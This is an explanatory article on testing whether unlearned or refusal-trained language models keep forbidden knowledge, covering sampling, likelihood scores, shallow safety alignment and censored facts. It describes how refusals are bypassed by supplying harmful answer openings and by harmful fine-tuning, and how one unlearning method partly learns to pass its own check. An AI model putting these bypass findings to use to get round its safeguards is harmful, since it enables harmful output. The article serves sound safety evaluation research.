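NPO leaks with an average probability of 0.206 per sample, but 128 samples expose only 74.5% of the questions. If every question had the average probability, 128 samples would expose practically all of them, so the probability must be far below average for many questions. The number of samples can also change the ranking of methods. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in one sample, but more often in 128.

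### How often an ignorant model leaks

The retrained model was never trained on text about these authors, yet for 62% of the questions at least one of its 128 answers counts as a leak. Some answers are easy to guess, such as the language an author writes in. The checking model can also make mistakes, and if it wrongly accepted 1% of answers, it would report at least one false leak among 128 answers 72% of the time.

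For this reason, taking more samples doesn't always separate knowledge from ignorance better. The gap between the original and retrained models is 0.119 with one sample, 0.283 with 32 and 0.264 with 128. After about 32 samples, lucky guesses begin to narrow the gap. Under greedy decoding, the original model's answers leaked on 34.3% of the questions and the retrained model's on 8.3%, a gap of 0.260. Greedy decoding therefore distinguished these two models nearly as well as any number of samples did.

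The comparison is similar for NPO, which leaked on 19.0% of the questions under greedy decoding, 10.7 points more than the retrained model. Under sampling, the gap was largest with 64 samples, at 12.7 points. Repeated sampling found many more correct answers from the NPO model, but the increase was nearly as large for the retrained model. The strongest evidence of residual knowledge is in individual answers such as Moshe Ben-David, which the retrained model didn't guess.

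Averages over samples can also hide changes on individual questions. In one unlearned model, greedy answers leaked on 19% of the questions. Sampling produced leaks 62.4% of the time on those questions and 10.7% of the time on the others. The overall average was 20.5%, close to the greedy rate, even though many questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding did leak under sampling.

With 128 samples, four methods score below the retrained model. RULE scores lowest because it trains directly against leaks. In each of three rounds, it draws 20 answers from the current model for each question about the forget set, adds the answers that the checking model flags to the forget set, and unlearns again. These rounds use the same kind of check as the final test, so a score near zero partly reflects learning to pass that check. The model has also stopped making correct guesses that a model never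 trained on the forget set would make.

That may be welcome to someone worried about leaks, but it is a failure for someone who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, because the missing guesses can themselves reveal the forget set. Dorna and colleagues measured this effect with membership inference, which uses a model's scores to tell whether a text was in its training data. They combined several such tests into a privacy score, where 1.00 means a match with the retrained reference. GradDiff had a forgetting score of 0.97, far above the reference's 0.31, but a privacy score of only 0.003. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiment, GradDiff barely forgot anything, so training settings must matter a great deal.

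Leakage was higher on MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the short answers by matching words. As the number of samples increased from one to 128, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.97 for the original model, from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO and from 0.15 to 0.68 for a version of RULE. As with bus route 669, the retrained model sometimes gave a correct answer, such as that Vodafone planned to cut 11,000 jobs.

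### A score that never moves

On WMDP's biosecurity questions, accuracy under leak@k rose with the number of samples for RMU but stayed at 26% for NPO at every setting. The rise for RMU is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that picked letters at random would have a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 samples. Random picking would have raised NPO's accuracy too, so its answers must have hardly varied between samples.

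Reisizadeh and colleagues suspected that NPO had disrupted the model's ability to choose an option. They added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and scored the text of the options instead of their letters. The new option scored highest 94.2% of the time for the NPO model, compared with 62.5% for RMU and 12.4% for the original model. So the 26% may reflect a broken answer format. But the high scores for "I don't know" don't prove that the model has hidden knowledge, because the other four options contain biological terms, and NPO may have made all such text unlikely, whether right or wrong.

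When the models had to answer without options, a judge found more leaks from RMU as the number of samples grew, but only with high randomness. NPO produced gibberish and scored zero. Both sampling tests therefore detected no leakage from NPO, but neither could show whether it had removed the knowledge or only broken the model's answers.

### Tests on models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues compared twelve scores on their 30 models that had learned TOFU's facts and 30 that hadn't. The table shows the results for eight of them, some based on probabilities and others on generated text. The last two columns split robustness into resistance to compression and resistance to relearning.

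| Score | Based on | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | Probabilities | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference from loss | Probabilities | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | Probabilities | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the answer | Probabilities | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | Probabilities | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
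| ROUGE on paraphrases | Generated text | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE with prompts meant to draw the answer out | Generated text | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE | Generated text | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Reading probabilities does not guarantee a better test. The plain probability of the answer was only slightly more faithful than ROUGE, and the probability of a paraphrase was the least faithful of the twelve metrics. Extraction strength had the best overall balance.

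The compression results can be read in two ways. Compression adds no knowledge, so if the probability of a forgotten answer rises afterwards, the earlier low probability was misleading. Dorna and colleagues count this against probability as a measure. But ROUGE may have stayed low before and after compression because the generated text never showed the knowledge. In that case, probability was the more informative measure after compression.

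None of the twelve scores uses the worst of many samples, so the comparison can't settle whether scoring beats repeated sampling.

### Which tests an outsider can run

Sampling works through any interface that returns text. It takes more computation than scoring, though the amount is manageable with a small model. Reisizadeh and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to generate 200 answers to each of TOFU's 400 questions and another 30 minutes to check them. Scoring takes only one pass for each question and answer, but the tester must be able to submit the answer and read the probability of each of its tokens.

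| Test | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Text output and control of the sampler | Answers that rank second at any position |
| Repeated sampling | Text output | Answers too unlikely to appear |
| Scoring a chosen answer | Probabilities for text the tester supplies | Wordings the tester didn't choose |
| Restoring the knowledge by further training | Weights, or an interface for training | Knowledge that the training doesn't bring back |

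Anyone who can download a model's weights can run all four. Commercial interfaces usually offer less. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes a feature of Google's Vertex AI service that returns the log-probability of each token the model chose and of its top alternatives. If a forbidden token isn't among those alternatives, the tester learns only that it is less likely than they are.

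Newer models often don't return even this much. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that these two models gave no log-probabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes the feature disappearing from Gemini 3 and 3.1 from one day to the next, and one user there also lost it on Gemini 2.5.

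In OpenAI's interface, access to log-probabilities depends on whether a model uses reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes getting them from those two models by turning reasoning off. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as able to run without reasoning, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the earlier rule still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return no log-probabilities.

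Reasoning would complicate scoring even with full access. If the model writes a passage $r$ before its answer $a$, the probability of the answer is a sum over every passage it might have written:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

A single pass gives only one term of this sum. To estimate the rest, the tester has to sample many passages of reasoning and score the answer after each one.

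## What do likelihoods show about models trained to refuse?

Refusal training aims to stop a model from answering certain questions, such as how to commit burglary, not to remove its knowledge. A high likelihood for a forbidden answer afterwards therefore doesn't mean the training failed. The model is better compared with its base model, the same network before it was trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The standard comparison for unlearning, a model that never learned the material, is wrong here. Scoring forbidden answers with both the base model and the refusal-trained model shows how far the training changed their probabilities.

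### Where the two versions differ

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful requests from a safety benchmark and had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each. Then they gave both versions the request and the answer, and compared their predictions at every position using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

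$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$, and $\pi$ is the probability each version gives to token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions.

In both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They illustrate it with an extreme case, in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token, $h_1$, to zero and leaves the rest, $h_{>1}$, certain:

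$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)=0\times 1=0$$

The complete answer has a probability of zero, yet the model would finish it every time if someone supplied the first token.

Length normalisation would nearly hide a smaller change of this kind. If refusal training lowered the first token's log-probability by 12 nats in a 100-token answer that had averaged −1 nat per token, the normalised probability would fall only from 0.37 to 0.33.

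A change to the opening can be enough because base models already know how refusals continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start with such phrases, they gave far fewer harmful answers, although nobody had trained them to refuse:

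| Start of the answer | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base (%) | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The divergence doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training, because a chat model also differs from its base model in tone, layout and many other respects. A further-training experiment by Qi and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the opening of a response matters. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests. The rate was 4.6% when they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones and constrained later tokens only loosely.

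They also tried to make refusal training affect later parts of the answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with replies it had given before this training.

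The divergence on later tokens rose. As Qi and colleagues note, divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model had become safer. They therefore gave the models the opening tokens of harmful answers and measured how often they continued harmfully. Given five tokens, the original chat model did so in 42.1% of cases and the retrained one in 2.8%. Given forty tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%.

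### Why training mostly changes the opening

Three papers from 2026 offer different explanations. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each complete answer a harm score and training lowers the expected score. Let $h_t$ be the score to expect once the first $t$ tokens are in place. Young proves that the gradient of the expected harm is a sum over positions:

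$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Training pushes the model to change its predictions at a position only if the choice of token there changes the expected score. Suppose every answer that opens with a refusal scores 0 and every other answer scores 1. The first token then determines the score, so the covariance at every later position is zero and training doesn't push the predictions there to change. Young calls the point where the score is determined the harm horizon. Young also proves a limit, for weak training pressure, on how far the predictions at each position can move from the base model's. The limit is proportional to how much uncertainty about the score that position resolves.

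On this account, better optimisation or more data of the same kind would not help, because the shallow solution is the best one for the objective. However, the argument treats each position as if it had its own parameters. A real transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update that changes the opening can also change what comes later. Some answers also turn harmful only after a harmless start, so their horizon is further along.

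In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that training on the later tokens of a written refusal changes the model little, even though every token has its own loss, because the base model can already predict them. For a correct token with probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that token's logit is $1-p$. At the start of a refusal, $p$ may be 0.01, which gives a gradient of 0.99. If $p$ later rises to 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01.

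One test of this used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both refusals and harmful answers. But it levelled off around 0.5, while the proof assumes values close to 1. At 0.5, the gradient from a single example is still substantial. The argument can still hold, because the average gradient for each logit over many examples is the difference between how often the token occurs in the training text and the probability the model gives it. If "help" is the next word in half of the refusals and the base model already gives it a probability of 0.5, the gradients cancel on average, even though no single word has a probability close to 1.

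Qi and colleagues report that the chat model's loss (the negative log-probability of each token) on harmful answers is highest at the start. Base models also have their highest loss at the start of an answer, so a low probability there is not by itself a sign of refusal training.

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency and influence every token after them, which leaves later tokens undertrained. The claim about shorter chains is doubtful for a transformer, because every position passes through the same number of layers.

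To find where refusal training was unfinished, the researchers listed "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model rates higher than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 such tokens at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were the end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets and other formatting. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models differ, the base model must rate some tokens higher, including any that refusal training has successfully suppressed. The counts therefore can't distinguish finished from unfinished training. The researchers also compared models from different releases, using Llama 3.1 for the base model and Llama 3 for the chat model.

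While the chat model was generating text, Bach and colleagues lowered the logit of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. When the chat model was given the first four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%, and accuracy on general benchmarks mostly stayed within a point or two. Because the correction only enlarges existing differences between the two models, refusal training must have left some trace in the predictions after the fourth token, even where the divergence is small.

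Training on refusals that follow a harmful start helps distinguish between the explanations. On Young's account, such examples should work because they reward a refusal at positions where the ordinary objective gives no signal. They should also work on Lyu and colleagues' account, because the base model assigns a very low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, which makes the gradient large. If the signal simply faded with distance, 256 examples should not have been enough to change the model's behaviour forty tokens into an answer.

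The effect weakens as the harmful answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma-2-9B model with this kind of training refused 58.1% of requests from one benchmark, while the ordinary chat model refused 0.4%. The drop could be due to fading signals or to a lack of training examples with such long harmful starts.

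### Improbable but still highly ranked

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) examined models that had learned to refuse partway through a harmful answer. After a harmful start, these models gave refusals a high probability and harmful continuations a low one. But tokens that would continue the harmful answer were often still among the twenty most likely, and the models could produce harmful content when those tokens were selected.

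Young's analysis suggests why. If training rewards a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens with strength $\beta$ and otherwise penalises departures from the base model, the best distribution beyond the harm horizon is

$$P^*(v)\;\propto\; P_{\text{base}}(v)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbf{1}[v\in\mathcal{R}]}$$

The formula raises the probability of the refusal tokens and keeps the probabilities of all other tokens in the same proportions to one another. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the base model gives refusal tokens a combined probability of 0.001 and the next harmful token a probability of 0.5, and that training then raises the combined refusal probability to 0.98.

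| | Base model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tokens together | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Next harmful token | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Harmful token's share of everything except refusals | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The harmful token is fifty times less likely, but its rank, a score already used in tests of unlearning, is just behind the refusals. The last row, which a tester can calculate from the same probabilities, shows that the relative probabilities of the non-refusing continuations haven't changed. The gap between probability and rank is much larger for longer answers. If each of twenty tokens fell from 0.5 to 0.01, their joint log-probability would drop by 78 nats while every token kept its rank.

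A high rank also needs a comparison, because the top twenty usually include common words that fit almost any sentence. Here, the recovered content shows that common words alone don't explain the ranks. The paper's remedy is to train models to pay less attention to the harmful start, which improved a standard score for harmful output by up to 4.7 times across three open models.

### Scoring the refusal

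A tester can also leave the forbidden answer aside and measure how likely the model is to refuse. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, collected 22 phrases that open a refusal and added up the probabilities of the complete phrases:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(q)=\sum_{s\in S}P(s\mid q)$$

The list $S$ can miss wordings or count overlapping ones twice, as with a sum over correct answers, but the tester doesn't have to write down any forbidden answers.

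In five models that write code, the probability of a refusal opening was between 0.52 and 0.92. Training on 300 harmful examples lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.07. Tian and colleagues' defence held it between 0.34 and 0.77 during the same training, by keeping the model's first prediction close to the original one and training the model on complete refusals.

But a likely opening does not guarantee a refusal. The researchers trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on a different harmful dataset and gave it 110 harmful requests:

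| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Opened with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even in the top group, more than two thirds of the answers turned harmful. Qi and colleagues saw the reverse in base models, where a refusal opening usually led to a safe answer. The harmful training seems to have changed what follows the opening more than the opening itself. A score for the opening is therefore a fair measure of refusal only while the model still follows that opening with the rest of the refusal.

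Young recommends measuring the probability of a refusal at several points in a harmful answer. The formula for $P^*$ gives the expected probabilities by adding $\beta$ to the base model's log-odds of refusing. If the base model has a 0.001 probability of refusing at some point, a $\beta$ of 5 raises this to 0.13 and a $\beta$ of 7 to 0.52. The same training gives less protection at points where the base model is less likely to refuse.

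### Signs of harmfulness inside the network

"Shallow" describes a model's predictions along one text, and a small change to that text can make the same model behave quite differently. Chat models receive conversations with markers that show who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn every 25 tokens into harmless and harmful answers, then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations at the marker to tell the two kinds of answer apart. It was right more than 99.5% of the time across several model families. Classifiers that used the activations at the last word of the answer did consistently worse.

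The marker also affected what the models wrote. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With the marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. So training had tied refusal to the start of a turn rather than to a position in the answer, and a new turn could trigger it at any point in the answer. A token-by-token comparison with the base model would miss this, because the harmful answers it scores don't contain the marker.

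The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that refusal training created the signal. A base model is trained on plenty of text about crime and may separate harmful answers from harmless ones just as well. The signal also doesn't guarantee a refusal. After three models had undergone harmful training, Tian and colleagues could still use the models' activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, with a score above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the same models complied with at least 96.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark.

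*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) uses "shallow" in another sense, to describe models that refuse harmful requests without reasoning about why the requests are harmful. Such a model could still refuse at every position in an answer.

### Facts withheld for political reasons

Politically censored facts are better than harmful instructions for testing what a model knows. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain facts about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and anyone can check those facts elsewhere. With harmful instructions, it is hard to say which details a model ought to know, and publishing them is risky.

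Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, ran a likelihood test on 31 such facts. Each comes with a short heading $c$, a true statement and several false ones in line with the official account. The score is the true statement's lead over its best rival:

$$m=\log P(a_{\text{true}}\mid c)-\max_i\,\log P(a_i\mid c)$$

Qwen3-8B-Base, from the Chinese company Alibaba, assigned the truth the higher likelihood for 14 of the 31 facts. It did so for 8 of the 9 statements whose wording Sanchez had rated neutral, 5 of the 17 in the two middle categories and 1 of the 5 rated provocative. Sanchez concludes that the model has the knowledge but suppresses it as the framing becomes more pointed.

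The test doesn't support that conclusion well, because the statements at different levels express different facts. The neutral statement about Tiananmen says that the government sent soldiers against protesters in 1989, and it leads by 17.96 nats. The provocative one says that China censors discussion of the massacre, and it trails by 17.56 nats. A model could know the first fact and not the second. One success in five is also close to chance, since a model choosing at random between one true statement and three false ones would pick the true one a quarter of the time.

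Another problem is that this is a base model. If it prefers the official account, the cause may be the text it learned from rather than any later training to withhold facts. Sanchez also didn't score the same statements with an uncensored model, which would have shown whether their wording was unusual.

Sanchez also trained a small add-on that adjusts the network's last activations, and tested it on facts not used to train it. With the add-on, the models rated the truth as more likely for 11% to 39% of these facts, depending on the add-on's design and the model's size. The reported rate without the add-on is 6.5%. For the 8B model, that figure conflicts with the 45% in the main test, which used the same 31 facts. Until someone explains the difference, the improvement is not good evidence of hidden knowledge.

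Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, make a stronger case by sampling. They wrote 90 questions on censored topics and collected more than 1,500 facts that answer them, using GPT-4.1-mini as a source and a second model as a check. They drew ten answers to each question from two Qwen3 chat models, which often stated falsehoods but sometimes gave the correct details. One question is about symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests. The facts collected for it include candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue, which a model is unlikely to name by luck.

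The censored models gave more of the facts when the prompt first showed examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions, or after training on honesty in general. None of the methods removed all the falsehoods. The censored models were also good at judging whether their own answers were false, nearly as good as an uncensored model.

These questions would make a better likelihood test than the 31 statements. A tester could pair each fact with false versions of the same length and form, then score them all with a censored chat model and its base model. If the fact scored higher than the false versions in the base model but lower in the chat model, the later training would have lowered its relative score. If it scored lower in both, the tester could not tell from the scores whether the model had learned the official version or had never learned the fact.

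## What must a score be compared with before it counts as evidence?

A model can give forbidden content a high likelihood without having learned it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one collection of pictures and then used it to score another collection. The table gives their results in bits per colour value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

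| Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures of a kind the model never saw |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, by an average of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 colour values in a picture. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't remove it. However, a model trained on house numbers assigned CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

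The explanation has to do with contrast. If the unfamiliar pictures $q$ and the training pictures $p^*$ have the same average colours, the difference in their average log-likelihood is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the shared average and $\Sigma$ measures how widely each collection spreads around it. The log-likelihood falls away from the average, so $H$ is negative and the collection with the smaller spread scores higher. House numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this approximation favours the house numbers whatever the model's weights. They could also raise the likelihood of either collection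 by moving its colours towards grey.

Those tests didn't include diffusion models, but a denoising error also depends on how plain the picture is. If a tester made a clothing model forget digits and digits still scored higher than clothes, that would not be evidence of memory, because a clothing model that had never seen a digit would also score digits higher. Scoring the same picture with two models avoids much of this problem, since the picture is equally plain for both.

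### Common and rare wordings

The likelihood of a text also depends on how common its words are. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a multiple-choice question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Different wordings of the right answer split the probability between them, so a rare wording can score lower than a wrong answer in common words. GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the right option was written as "U.S. of A."

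Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the answer's prior log-probability, which they measure after a short neutral text $d$ such as "the answer is:":

$$\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(a\mid d)$$

The difference measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. It has the same form as an image model's gap between the prompt and the null condition. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. On an easier set it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, apparently because many right answers there were stock phrases, whose high prior probability was a useful clue.

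Another experiment removed the competition altogether. Asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although both are good reasons. When the reason came first, the sentence about the bar closing scored about −12 in both cases. A tester could likewise score the same sentence after the true fact and after several false ones, provided the model can use the fact to predict that sentence.

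In the invented Varchi example, the treated model rated Florence 500 times as likely as Geneva. Suppose that it gives Florence 2% and Geneva 0.4% when the question doesn't name the historian. The cities' general popularity then accounts for a factor of 5 and leaves a factor of 100. Varchi's Italian name could still explain the remaining factor, and the correction can't remove the name's effect because the name appears only in the original question.

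### Answers an ignorant model can work out

A model may also infer a forgotten fact from material it was allowed to keep. Khan and colleagues trained image-and-text models on multiple-choice questions, then trained reference models without the questions to be forgotten. The reference models still answered 77% to 85% of those questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to related material in the retain set. The reference models also started from pretrained models and could use the images, so some answers probably needed no related material.

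An unlearning method that lowers accuracy on such questions to 25% has therefore far overshot the target. Khan and colleagues measured each unlearned model's distance from its reference by adding the differences in accuracy on the forget and retain sets. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with gentle updates, ranking six methods by low forget accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by closeness to the reference. With the strongest updates, one ranking was the reverse of the other on one benchmark and nearly so on the second, because the methods that lowered forget accuracy most also damaged the answers the model was supposed to keep.

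Each of the following comparisons deals with some of these problems:

| Compare the score with | What this accounts for | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same content in the original model | How plain or predictable the content is | Guesses that need no memory |
| The same content in a retrained reference | Guesses and inferences from kept material | Variation between retrainings |
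| Similar content that was never in the training data | General damage from unlearning | Differences between the two sets of content |
| False but plausible answers | Damage to all answers of that form | Hints in the question |
| The same answer after a neutral text | Common and rare wordings | Hints in the question |

Comparison with the original model also shows whether unlearning achieved more than doing nothing. Khan and colleagues excluded unlearned models that had lost too much accuracy on the retain set, which left 170. Of these, 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model was, but only 65 were closer in their predicted probabilities on the forget set. A method can thus bring accuracy to the right level while moving the predicted probabilities further from those of an ignorant model.

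### Testing the whole distribution

TOFU combines false answers with a retrained reference. It computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with each model, and checks whether the two collections of ratios could come from the same distribution. If $F_u(x)$ and $F_r(x)$ are the shares of questions with a ratio of at most $x$ in the unlearned and retrained models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

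$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_u(x)-F_r(x)\rvert$$

The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Papers such as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) report it as "forget quality". A value near zero means the models differ detectably, while a high value means only that the test found no difference.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions (20 for each of two authors), and its largest has 400 (20 for each of twenty authors). If $D$ is 0.2 in both cases, the standard approximation gives a p-value of about 0.40 for the smallest set and about 0.0000002 for the largest. A model would easily pass the test on the smallest set but fail on the largest with the same $D$, so forget quality shouldn't be used to compare distances across forget sets of different sizes.

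The test also doesn't account for which question produced which ratio, since swapping the ratios of two questions leaves $D$ unchanged. An unlearned model could therefore match the reference overall while retaining a fact that the reference never learned, as long as its ratio on some other question offset the difference. Comparing the two models question by question would reveal this.

### PrivLeak and Min-K%

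Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test whether an outsider could tell that the forgotten texts had ever been in the training data. Their measure, PrivLeak, starts from a score called Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least likely tokens of a text:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $M$ is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising tokens, and training on the text makes them less surprising. The score is sensitive to those few tokens. If one token in twelve falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.01, the average log-probability drops by 0.375 nats, while the average over the two least likely tokens drops by 2.25 nats. *SALAD* (2025) describes a variant, Min-K%++, that also adjusts for how the model distributes its probability over tokens.

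Lee and colleagues then compare the forgotten texts with a holdout set of similar texts that the model never saw. For news, they randomly divided BBC articles into forget, retain and holdout sets, so the forgotten and holdout articles should differ only by chance. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises how well the score separates the two groups. PrivLeak is its relative difference from the same figure for a retrained model:

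$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A large negative PrivLeak means that the model has unlearned too little, and a large positive one means that it has unlearned too much. These signs require the AUC to be the chance that a random forgotten text has a lower score than a random holdout text. The retrained model should have an AUC near 0.5. Relative to a baseline of 0.5, a model that remembers the texts and has an AUC of 0.01 has a PrivLeak of −98%. If unlearning makes the texts so improbable that the AUC reaches 0.95, PrivLeak is +90%.

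Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested, only one avoided severe leakage, although most reduced word-for-word recitation. More recently, *GROM* (2026) reported a PrivLeak of −0.22 in one of its tests on MUSE. This is a percentage, so with a reference AUC of 0.5 the two models' AUCs would differ by only about 0.001. *SALAD* uses the same name for the plain difference between the AUCs, and on that scale −0.22 would be a severe failure. Very small values are also a poor basis for ranking methods, because Min-K% can vary widely with the choice of texts, as *EvoMU* warns.

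PrivLeak can be zero even when unlearning has failed in two opposite ways. Suppose a model still remembers half the texts it was meant to forget and has over-suppressed the rest, so that half score above every holdout text and half score below every one. The AUC is then exactly 0.5. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores would give $D=0.5$ and detect the problem.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes a finer test that treats each text separately. The tester collects the text's scores from many models that unlearned it and many that never saw it, then asks which group better explains the score from the model under test:

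$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{forgotten})}{p(s\mid\text{unseen})}$$

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the model once learned the text, whether the score is unusually high or low. Using this ratio avoids the averaging in PrivLeak but requires many more models.

Testers who leave out the reference can get the opposite result from a membership test. Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate forgotten from unseen questions by the model's confidence, and scored it from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For one model on the MMBench benchmark, the classifier scored 0.19 on the retrained reference and 0.01 on the original. A tester who assumed that lower was better would have preferred the original, even though it had learned all the questions.

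### When nobody can afford to retrain

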